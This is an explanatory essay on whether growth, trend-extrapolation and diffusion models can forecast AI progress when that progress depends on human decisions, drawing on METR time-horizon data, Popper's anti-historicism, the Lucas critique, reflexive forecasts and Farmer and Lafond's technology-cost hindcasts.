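# Can models of economic growth and technology diffusion predict AI development when it depends on human decisions?

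## What the models forecast and where human decisions enter

Economists, forecasters and AI researchers use models to predict how fast artificial intelligence will improve and spread. Most of these models rely on patterns in past data. For example, developers' use of computing power has grown by a fairly steady factor each year, and many earlier technologies spread along similarly shaped curves. But these patterns depend on human decisions. A company that has raised its budget every year can stop, and a government can ban what it used to permit, so forecasting AI partly means forecasting what people will decide.

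A chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrates the problem. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to estimate the task length at which an AI would succeed half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months.

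The simplest way to forecast is to extend such a line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extended METR's estimate of how much faster AI is advancing at the developer Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation may leave less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI themselves, but acknowledged that the laboratories could choose to stop or others could stop them.

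Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, attribute the steady growth of AI time horizons largely to spending. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Spending on chips raises effective compute both directly and by supporting the experiments that improve algorithms. As a result, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the current trend is extrapolated. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

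Their evidence for this link is modest. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies. On logarithmic scales, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in horizon within each model family and benchmark, though the relationship flattened somewhat at the top. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive. The model also assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This rules out the feedback Mowshowitz expects, in which AI researchers find improvements faster than new chips arrive. The two forecasts therefore differ on an unsettled question about research as well as on whether investors will keep paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of current frontier training runs at about $500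 million and of the next generation at $1–10 billion. According to the report, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially without continued investment.

### Four things a forecast may be about

A forecast may concern inputs (spending, chips and researchers), capability (what an AI system can do), diffusion (how the technology spreads among its users over time) or economic effect (such as a change in output or employment). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use a similar division and point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey that they cite, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

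Inputs are the easiest of the four to break into components. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that each year computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by a little over 11 a year, which they round down to 10, so it would grow ten-billion-fold over ten years. They estimate that if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work about a millionfold. Budget decisions therefore account for roughly a factor of 10,000 in this calculation, and the trend would continue more slowly without them. But the calculation assumes that progress in algorithms doesn't depend on budgets, which Whitfill and colleagues deny.

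Nobody has established how to convert a forecast of AI capability into a forecast of economic effect. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside two developers. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are misleading. They may simply measure something narrower than work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR warns that most jobs are messier. Either way, a capability forecast alone gives a poor estimate of what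 AI will do in an office.

### Families of method

Trend extrapolation fits a line to past data and extends it. Adoption curves describe how a technology spreads, usually as an S-curve that rises slowly at first, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. Growth models use systems of equations to describe how labour, capital and research effort produce output and new knowledge. The AI Futures Model, for instance, simulates AI speeding up AI research. Expert judgement comes from surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. Scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, describe one possible course of events in detail.

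Each forecasting method accounts for human decisions differently. A trend line's slope includes their effects but doesn't show them separately. In an S-curve, they partly determine the ceiling, which early data barely constrain. METR declines to fit an S-curve to time horizons because the early part looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. A growth model must include decisions as explicit parameters, such as the share of income that goes into research. Experts weigh them privately. Only a scenario describes them as events, but it covers just one of very many possible paths.

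### Three levels of decision

Researchers choose which problems to work on, organisations set budgets and release policies, and states permit, fund or ban AI development. How much these choices reduce a forecast's accuracy depends more on how many people are choosing and whether they choose alike than on how free each person is.

Suppose 10,000 researchers each choose between two lines of work, independently and at even odds. The expected number on either line is 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. About 95 times in 100, the share on either line falls between 49% and 51%. A forecaster can therefore predict the total very well without being able to predict any one person's choice. Now suppose three companies each decide whether to double their spending, independently and at even odds. All three make the same choice one time in four. The standard deviation of the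 share that doubles is 29 percentage points, compared with half a point for the share of researchers on either line.

Large numbers make the overall share predictable only while the choices stay independent. If every pair of choices has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the share of n choosers who pick a given option is 0.5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). A correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard deviation for the 10,000 researchers from half a percentage point to 16 points, the same as for ten independent researchers. For the three companies, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of a unanimous choice from 25% to 62.5%.

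AI companies' spending decisions are probably correlated. Sarma and colleagues note that a handful of firms hold most of the capital, and that each may spend because falling behind a rival would be catastrophic, whatever it believes about AI. A shared forecast can have the same effect. Gordon Moore said that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Such correlation keeps a trend unusually smooth while everyone follows it, but it also means that when one firm cuts back, others may well do the same.

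Averaging also requires that the outcome depend on the total of many contributions. Genewein and colleagues think this holds for algorithms, where gains come more from many incremental changes than from a few breakthroughs. When progress depends on a single discovery, having many researchers does little to make it predictable, and the forecaster faces Karl Popper's argument that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow.

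### Kinds of forecast

A distributional forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of one number. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made in early 2026 and soon judged too low. When Cotra made the forecast, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, Cotra set the median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15. In May, months before the forecast's end date, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range that includes Cotra's median.

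A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance actually happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast. Forecasters have scored records on short-range AI questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that skill at predicting a benchmark score a year ahead may not carry over to predicting the arrival of human-level AI, an event with no past cases to score.

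A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event or decision occurs, such as the chance of one-month time horizons by 2030 if OpenAI cuts its spending plans. A causal forecast estimates how much the decision itself would change the outcome. People often confuse the two. OpenAI might cut spending because its models had stopped improving, and the conditional probability would then be low for reasons that have little to do with the cut. Whitfill and colleagues make a causal forecast by changing the path of compute while holding the rest of their model fixed, and they find a delay of four years. A minister considering a limit on data centres needs a causal forecast, though it is only as reliable as the model used to produce it.

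A structural break is a lasting change in the trend or relationship on which a model was fitted. AI may have gone through one recently. Progress on Anthropic's benchmark index has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains much of the gain, but it has no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's decision to withhold this evidence directly limits what outsiders can forecast.

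Even a temporary change in the pace of growth has a lasting effect on time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and that doubling times return to seven months. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

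### Rate, direction and date

Predicting how fast AI improves, which abilities improve, and when AI will reach a given level are three different tasks.

The rate is the firmest of the three, within limits. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. But that check leaves open which years and which tasks belong in the fit, and both matter. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The choice of years matters more. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, and five further doublings would bring that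 to about 170 hours:

| Years in the fit | Doubling time | Time for five doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 2.7 years | mid-2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting level moves these dates by three to eight months, while the choice of years moves them by nearly a year and a half.

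The direction of AI development is harder to read from a chart, because one line averages over many abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved faster at coding and mathematics partly because a program can check the answers. This suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Whether models' judgement catches up depends on whether researchers find a comparable training signal for it, and whether their employers fund the search.

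Predicting a date requires a starting level, a threshold, and a rate of progress that holds until the threshold is reached. Dates for more distant thresholds are therefore less reliable. In the projections of Whitfill and colleagues, the same slowdown in spending delays long horizons and high success rates the most, because more of the progress toward them must happen after spending growth slows.

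## Arguments from theory that knowledge and choices cannot be predicted

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the history of a society that keeps learning, because nobody can predict what it will learn. The argument appears in *The Poverty of Historicism*, his 1957 book against historicism, his term for attempts to predict the future of societies from laws or trends in their past. His main target was Marxism, which held that capitalism must give way to socialism. Many AI forecasts similarly extend a past trend into years when researchers will be using ideas that nobody has had yet.

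Economists and other social scientists have also argued that prediction is difficult because people may change their behaviour when a government changes its policy or when someone publishes a forecast.

### Popper's argument

*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, an essay that applies Popper's argument to AI, quotes the five statements in which Popper summed it up. In shortened form they are:

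1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. A theory of history that yields predictions, as theoretical physics does, is therefore impossible.
5. The central aim of historicism is therefore mistaken.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second statement, which Popper defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the point with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. But the example supports Popper less than it seems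 to. Malthus assumed that food production would grow too slowly to keep up with population, and a contemporary who expected harvests to improve faster could have been right without knowing anything about artificial fertiliser.

Popper admitted that the short defence was not a logical proof. He published a fuller defence in *The Open Universe* (1982) and credited its technique to Alan Turing. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper set out to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

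According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Suppose a computer has a complete description of its current state and of every relevant law of nature, and someone asks it what it will know in an hour. The answer depends on all the calculations it will do during that hour, including those that produce the answer. Popper argued that the computer has to work through those steps, so it cannot have the answer before the hour is up. A second computer could try to predict the first from outside, but once they exchange results they form one larger system with the same problem.

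Another version of the argument applies however long the calculation takes. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács imagines Peter, whose brain works like a deterministic machine. Peter has all the data needed to calculate his next decision, and a screen shows him the result before he acts. Reading it changes the state of his brain, so the calculation is out of date. Calculating again with the new information doesn't help, because reading the new result changes his brain once more. Takács also describes a device with two lamps. A perfect predictor must announce at 11:59 which lamp will light up at noon, and the device then lights the other one.

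Philosophers disagree about how much these cases prove. Takács reports that Rummens and Cuypers (2010) think the predictions fail because they are announced. Someone who calculates how a neighbour will vote and seals the prediction in an envelope can be right, because the neighbour can't defy a prediction they haven't seen. Gijsbers (2023) replied that secrecy may not be enough, since a system that can run the same calculation can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Gijsbers bases this on Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Takács sides with Gijsbers. Either way, the cases rule out only a perfect predictor of everything. AI forecasters want to be approximately right about a few quantities, and most of those quantities don't depend on people trying to prove the forecast wrong.

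### What Popper's argument leaves open

Some critics think the second statement is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know later but don't know now. Nobody can know such things now, but it doesn't follow that there are any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains a question the class can't answer. The article accepts that undiscovered knowledge will probably shape history, as it has in the past. But that conclusion comes from experience, which can also show how large the effect of new discoveries tends to be.

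Popper's argument rules out predicting the full content of a discovery, because anyone who could completely describe the next major training algorithm would already have it. But people can often correctly predict something less specific. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Popper's defenders reply that these people predicted only that the knowledge would exist, not what it would consist of. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a company deciding how many chips to buy needs to know how efficient algorithms will be in three years, but not how they will work.

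Whether the rate of progress is predictable depends largely on how many discoveries contribute to it. Suppose a field makes an average of 100 small improvements a year, each cutting the cost of some task by 1%. If they arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the number per year has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. Within a year, the cost typically falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its starting level. About 95% of the time, it ends the year between 30% and 45% of that level.

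Now suppose the field makes one large improvement a year on average, and each cuts the cost to 37% of its previous level. The cost stays the same in the 37% of years with no improvement, and falls to 13% or lower in the 26% of years with at least two. The forecaster knows nothing about the content of the improvements in either field, yet can predict next year's cost quite well in the field with many small improvements and very badly in this one. If Genewein and colleagues are right about algorithms, AI is closer to the predictable case. The calculation still assumes that the average rate stays constant, which Popper's argument gives no reason to expect.

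Some of Popper's defenders extend his argument from the content of discoveries to their timing. *Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem* holds that nobody can estimate how long a discovery will take before someone makes it, "not even close". Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and nothing in its statement indicated that they would. But a forecaster can give probabilities for a date without being able to name it. If a discovery has the same small chance of arriving every year and the average wait is 50 years, there is a 10% chance that it arrives within about five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 115. That range is too wide for most plans, but it is enough to show that a government would be unwise to count on having 20 years to prepare.

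Popper's own theory of probability allows for such forecasts. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained the theory in a 1983 review of Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books. According to Popper, a coin has a propensity of one half to land heads, which is a property of the coin just as its mass is. The propensity is real even if nobody can predict a single toss. Maynard Smith came to accept this view, and also agreed that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. The theory is difficult to apply to AI because propensities are hard to measure for events that happen only once. Anyone can estimate a coin's propensity by tossing it many times, but nobody can rerun the 2020s to see how often AI reaches a given level by 2030.

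### Laws and trends

A forecaster can measure a cost trend precisely and still have no reason to think it will continue. Popper distinguished scientific laws, which hold everywhere and always, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produce them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper thought science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Unconditional long-range predictions work for eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human societies are neither.

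Some AI forecasts are conditional predictions of the kind that Popper accepted. For example, the model of Whitfill and colleagues predicts how much AI progress would slow if spending grew more slowly. A date extrapolated from a trend is a prediction of this kind only if the forecaster adds that it depends on the causes of the trend persisting.

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that Popper's argument would also rule out planning for climate change. Technology and economic growth will affect the climate of 2100, but nobody concludes that forecasts of it are worthless. Daniel considers forecasting AI a harder problem of the same kind. The essay on longtermism replies that the two problems differ in kind, because climate forecasts use physical laws such as the greenhouse effect, while AI forecasts use trends, which can stop.

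This reply covers only part of a climate forecast. Physics predicts how much the planet will warm for a given quantity of emissions, but that quantity depends on future inventions and political decisions, as AI development does. The essay also accepts that people may extrapolate trends as long as they don't extend them arbitrarily far. How far they can extend them is a question about evidence that Popper's logic cannot settle. Yet the essay calls it completely nonsensical to predict human-level AI within 50 years. This claim is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof does not rule out estimating the chance that a discovery will arrive within a given period.

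### When policy changes: the Lucas critique

Even without new discoveries, a policy change can undermine the model used to predict its effects. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments evaluated proposed policies with large statistical models that economists had estimated from past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationships in these models partly reflect what people expect the government to do. When the policy changes, people revise their expectations and act differently, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold.

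A standard example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government accepts more inflation to lower unemployment, much or all of the gain in employment disappears once workers and employers come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages. The old data were accurate, but they came from a period when people didn't expect a government to exploit the relationship.

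The same thing could happen to a trend in AI spending. Suppose a company invests 40% of the revenue it expects over the next two years. Its revenue this year is $10 billion, and it expects revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year, to $25 billion and then $62.5 billion. It therefore invests $35 billion, which is 40% of the $87.5 billion total. A forecaster who doesn't know the company's rule sees only that spending is always 3.5 times current revenue and that both grow 2.5-fold a year.

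Then the government announces that it will soon restrict the sale of advanced AI systems, and the company lowers its expected growth to 1.5-fold a year. It now expects revenue of $15 billion and then $22.5 billion, so it invests 40% of the total, or $15 billion. The forecaster's ratio still gives $35 billion, more than twice the true figure, because current revenue hasn't changed and the restriction hasn't begun. An announcement could also raise spending. If the government said that it would stop approving data centres two years from now, companies might hurry to build them, and the old ratio would give too low a forecast.

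Lucas proposed modeling the things that a policy change doesn't affect, such as people's aims and the technology available to them. A forecaster who knew the 40% rule and asked the company what revenue it expected would correctly predict $15 billion. But the rule might change too. A company that fears losing to a rival could decide to invest 90% of its expected revenue, and a forecaster couldn't foresee this from data from calmer years. Lucas's argument also doesn't establish how much people will adjust in any particular case. If policy stays the same, or changes in ways that people already expected, a trend may remain reliable for years.

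Some of the relationships that AI forecasters use are much less exposed to this problem. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, describes scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2022 that the error follows

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants, and E is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Doubling N cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the third by about 18%. A ban on new data centres wouldn't change these percentages, although a better training method might. What it would change is how much computing power companies buy. A forecast that multiplies a spending trend by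 a scaling law therefore combines a relationship that depends heavily on policy with one that hardly does, and the Lucas critique applies mainly to the spending.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton described one form in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors believe it and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank then fails because it cannot pay them all at once.

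People can also make a forecast fail by reacting to it. McDonough suggests that Marx's predictions failed partly because Marx published them. Capitalists could read about the weaknesses that were supposed to destroy capitalism and then change their practices to prevent a revolution. This is plausible, but the effect of Marx's books is hard to separate from that of elections, trade unions and rising wages.

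Two papers from 1954 argued that a forecaster can often publish a correct forecast even if people react to it. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* considered voters who switch to the leading or trailing candidate after seeing a poll. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered economic forecasts, such as predictions of prices. Both papers found that a correct public forecast exists if people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

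For example, suppose that a technology has an 80% chance of arriving by some date if nobody expects it, and that higher forecasts lead people to oppose it. After a forecaster publishes a probability F, the true probability becomes

p = 0.8 − 0.5F

A forecaster who ignores the reaction publishes 0.8, and the true probability falls to 0.4. A correct forecast F must equal the probability that results from publishing it. Solving F = 0.8 − 0.5F gives F ≈ 0.533. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

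A fixed point must exist whenever the reaction is continuous. A forecast of 0 cannot be higher than the resulting probability and a forecast of 1 cannot be lower, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. In this example, the forecaster can also find the fixed point by trial and error. Publishing 0.8 gives a probability of 0.4, publishing 0.4 gives 0.6, and publishing each new result in turn gives 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525, approaching 0.533.

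Now suppose the government bans the technology whenever the published forecast reaches 0.5. The probability is 0.8 without a ban and 0.1 with one.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability if people react gradually | Resulting probability if the government bans at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Under the ban rule, no published forecast is correct, even if the forecaster understands the technology and the government perfectly. Any forecast below 0.5 leaves the probability at 0.8, and any forecast of 0.5 or more reduces it to 0.1. The government behaves like Takács's device with the two lamps, although it isn't trying to prove the forecaster wrong.

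This result depends on the sharp threshold. If the chance of a ban instead rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 0.4 to certainty at 0.6, the reaction is continuous. A forecast of 0.489 is then correct, because it produces a 44% chance of a ban, and 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.44 is about 0.49. But trial and error no longer works. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and uses each outcome as the next forecast gets 0.45, then 0.625, and from then on alternates between 0.1 and 0.8. Finding the correct value requires knowing in advance how the government will react, which is usually harder to estimate than the technology.

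A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast private, or by publishing a conditional forecast that gives a probability of 0.8 without a ban and 0.1 with one. Both probabilities remain correct whatever the government does.

Self-fulfilling forecasts create a different problem, because more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose that investors fund a technology only if the published forecast is at least 0.5, and that its chance of success is 0.8 with their money and 0.1 without it. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.1 would then both be correct if published. Whichever one the forecaster publishes will look accurate, even though the other would have led to a very different result. The semiconductor industry's roadmap, a shared plan for future chips, may have owed some of its accuracy to this effect.

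Kasy describes something similar in AI. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published influential scaling laws, which suggested that larger models trained on more data would keep improving. According to Kasy, these results set off a race to build larger models. The scaling laws therefore helped bring about the spending, and with it the rapid progress that forecasters later extrapolated. The laws themselves were not self-fulfilling, since they only describe what happens if someone trains a larger model.

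Public warnings can also prompt a reaction. In May 2023, a group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited such warnings when proposing international measures on AI. But a proposal does not by itself change how AI develops. The fixed-point examples show how a strong reaction would affect a forecast, but nobody knows how strongly people react to AI forecasts.

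### Inevitability and choice

Some writers on AI avoid all of these difficulties by arguing that individual discoveries and decisions do not affect where AI ends up. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this view to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge predicted a technological singularity, a point at which machines become more intelligent than people and change the world beyond recognition. He thought the singularity was more certain than any account of how it would happen. In 1993 he named three causes: steadily accelerating technology, machines that improve themselves, and competition among people to be first.

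The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over and rises more steeply, so that together they produce continuous exponential growth. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns, traces it back to the Big Bang, and expects it to lead to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

In Popper's terms, Kurzweil treats a trend as a law, but calling it a law doesn't explain why a new technology must always be ready when the old one levels off. Fisher and Severini give an early example of how such reasoning can fail. Starting from the doubling rate of coal production, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

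Sceptics have made the same kind of mistake. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth under competition naturally follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had described the prediction as notional, but the result shows that assuming a natural ceiling can be as misleading as assuming growth without limit.

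According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who expects AI to transform society has to show three things: that intelligence is possible without a biological brain and people could recognise it, that history will continue to work as it has in the past, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three. They contrast this with the more modest position of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks that progress will probably continue and that superintelligence is probably feasible, but accepts that he could be wrong about either.

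*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* doubts that evidence can settle any of these questions. That seems too pessimistic about the first. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, and researchers can test for this without deciding whether the system truly understands anything. The other two questions are harder to settle, since no amount of past data proves that a trend will continue. The paper therefore places forecasts of a singularity on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he dismissed as prophecy.

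Competition is the best reason to think that AI progress doesn't depend on particular people, because it explains why different people would make the same choice. If one company stops, another takes its place. But to call the outcome inevitable, Vinge would have to show that no group able to stop AI development would ever agree to do so, and that no single actor could prevent it. That is a prediction about politics, and Lucas's and Merton's objections both apply to it. Fisher and Severini add that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that believes a rival will certainly build AGI has a reason to build it first, and its investment makes the belief more accurate.

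Kasy calls the progress of AI "not fate but rather a product of human choices" and argues that whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy decides what AI systems are trained to do. Kasy concludes that the central conflicts are between groups of people, and that the people AI affects should have a say in its goals.

To refute the claim of inevitability, Kasy would have to show that some of the people who made choices along the way could realistically have chosen otherwise, and that AI would then have developed differently. His own history of scaling makes this hard to show for the pace of progress. He argues that the returns to scale forced any company that wanted to lead the industry to invest heavily in computing power and data. If so, different executives would probably have made similar decisions. Another company might also have found scaling laws if OpenAI hadn't. Researchers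 at Google DeepMind were studying them by 2022, although they already had OpenAI's results to build on.

Kasy himself forecasts that a shortage of training data will ultimately limit language models, however much companies choose to spend. Like the forecasts he criticises, this one rests on a technical relationship. METR found that progress at Anthropic was faster after October 2025, which doesn't refute Kasy's forecast but suggests that the limit had not yet been reached there.

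Kasy's argument is stronger about what AI systems do than about how fast they improve. After training a model on text, companies adjust it using human ratings, and they decide what the raters should reward. With the same computers and data, a social media company can likewise set its algorithm to maximise the time people spend on the site or to pursue another goal. A forecast of computing power does not help predict which goal the company will choose.

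## Tests of trend extrapolation on past technologies and on AI

Popper pointed out that a trend can stop. Researchers can use hindcasts to measure how often trends do stop and how wrong forecasters are when that happens. A hindcast is a forecast made with only the data available at a past date and then scored against what happened next.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They started with 66, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database of published data, and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. Costs for the other 53 fell at very different rates, including about 39% a year for transistors, about 10% for solar panels and 2% for milk.

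### How forecast errors grow

Their model is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage every year. They write it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Because y is a logarithm, equal steps in y correspond to equal percentage changes in cost.

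In a random walk model, shocks accumulate. Suppose a silicon shortage pushes the price of solar panels 20% above its trend. A forecaster using a fitted straight line expects the price to return to that line next year. In a random walk, the price resumes its usual rate of decline from the higher level, so the shock affects every later price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than a fitted line, especially a few years ahead.

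To forecast τ years ahead, they average the m most recent yearly changes and assume that the cost will keep changing at that rate. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and because they are independent, their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy changes and so has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². The total variance is therefore

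K²(τ + τ²/m)

For example, suppose a product costs $100 today and a forecaster has data on ten past yearly changes in its cost. Let μ be −0.10 and K be 0.15, roughly the values for solar panels.

| Years ahead | τ + τ²/m | Share of variance due to error in the drift | Median forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 17% | $82 | $52–129 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 33% | $61 | $27–136 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | $37 | $10–137 |

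The ranges treat K as known, and would be wider if the forecaster had to estimate it from the same ten changes. The lower limit drops quickly while the upper limit hardly moves, so the forecaster can't rule out that the product will cost more than it does now, even in ten years. With 20 past changes instead of ten, the ten-year factor falls from 20 to 15, but it can't fall below 10 however many past changes the forecaster has.

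Technologies that improved faster were also less steady. Across the data, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate of improvement, and this relationship accounted for 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that faster progress may amplify fluctuations, or that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return.

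### What the hindcasts found

Each hindcast used only six years of data, or five yearly changes, to forecast up to 20 years ahead. Many of the 6,391 forecasts overlapped, so Farmer and Lafond compared the results with those from simulated datasets with the same structure.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond explain this by correlation between shocks. In their extended model, the yearly change is

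y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

where v(t) is the new shock and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that feeds into this year's change. If θ is 0.63, a surprise rise of 10% tends to bring another of about 6% the following year. Shocks that reinforce each other in this way nearly double the variance of long-range forecasts. In the example above, the ten-year range widens from $10–137 to $6–211.

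Farmer and Lafond set θ to 0.63 because this value reproduced the errors they had observed. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records, the average was only 0.25, which is too low to explain errors of that size. The records are too short to give reliable estimates, so this isn't a clear contradiction. But the higher value may partly make up for something the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

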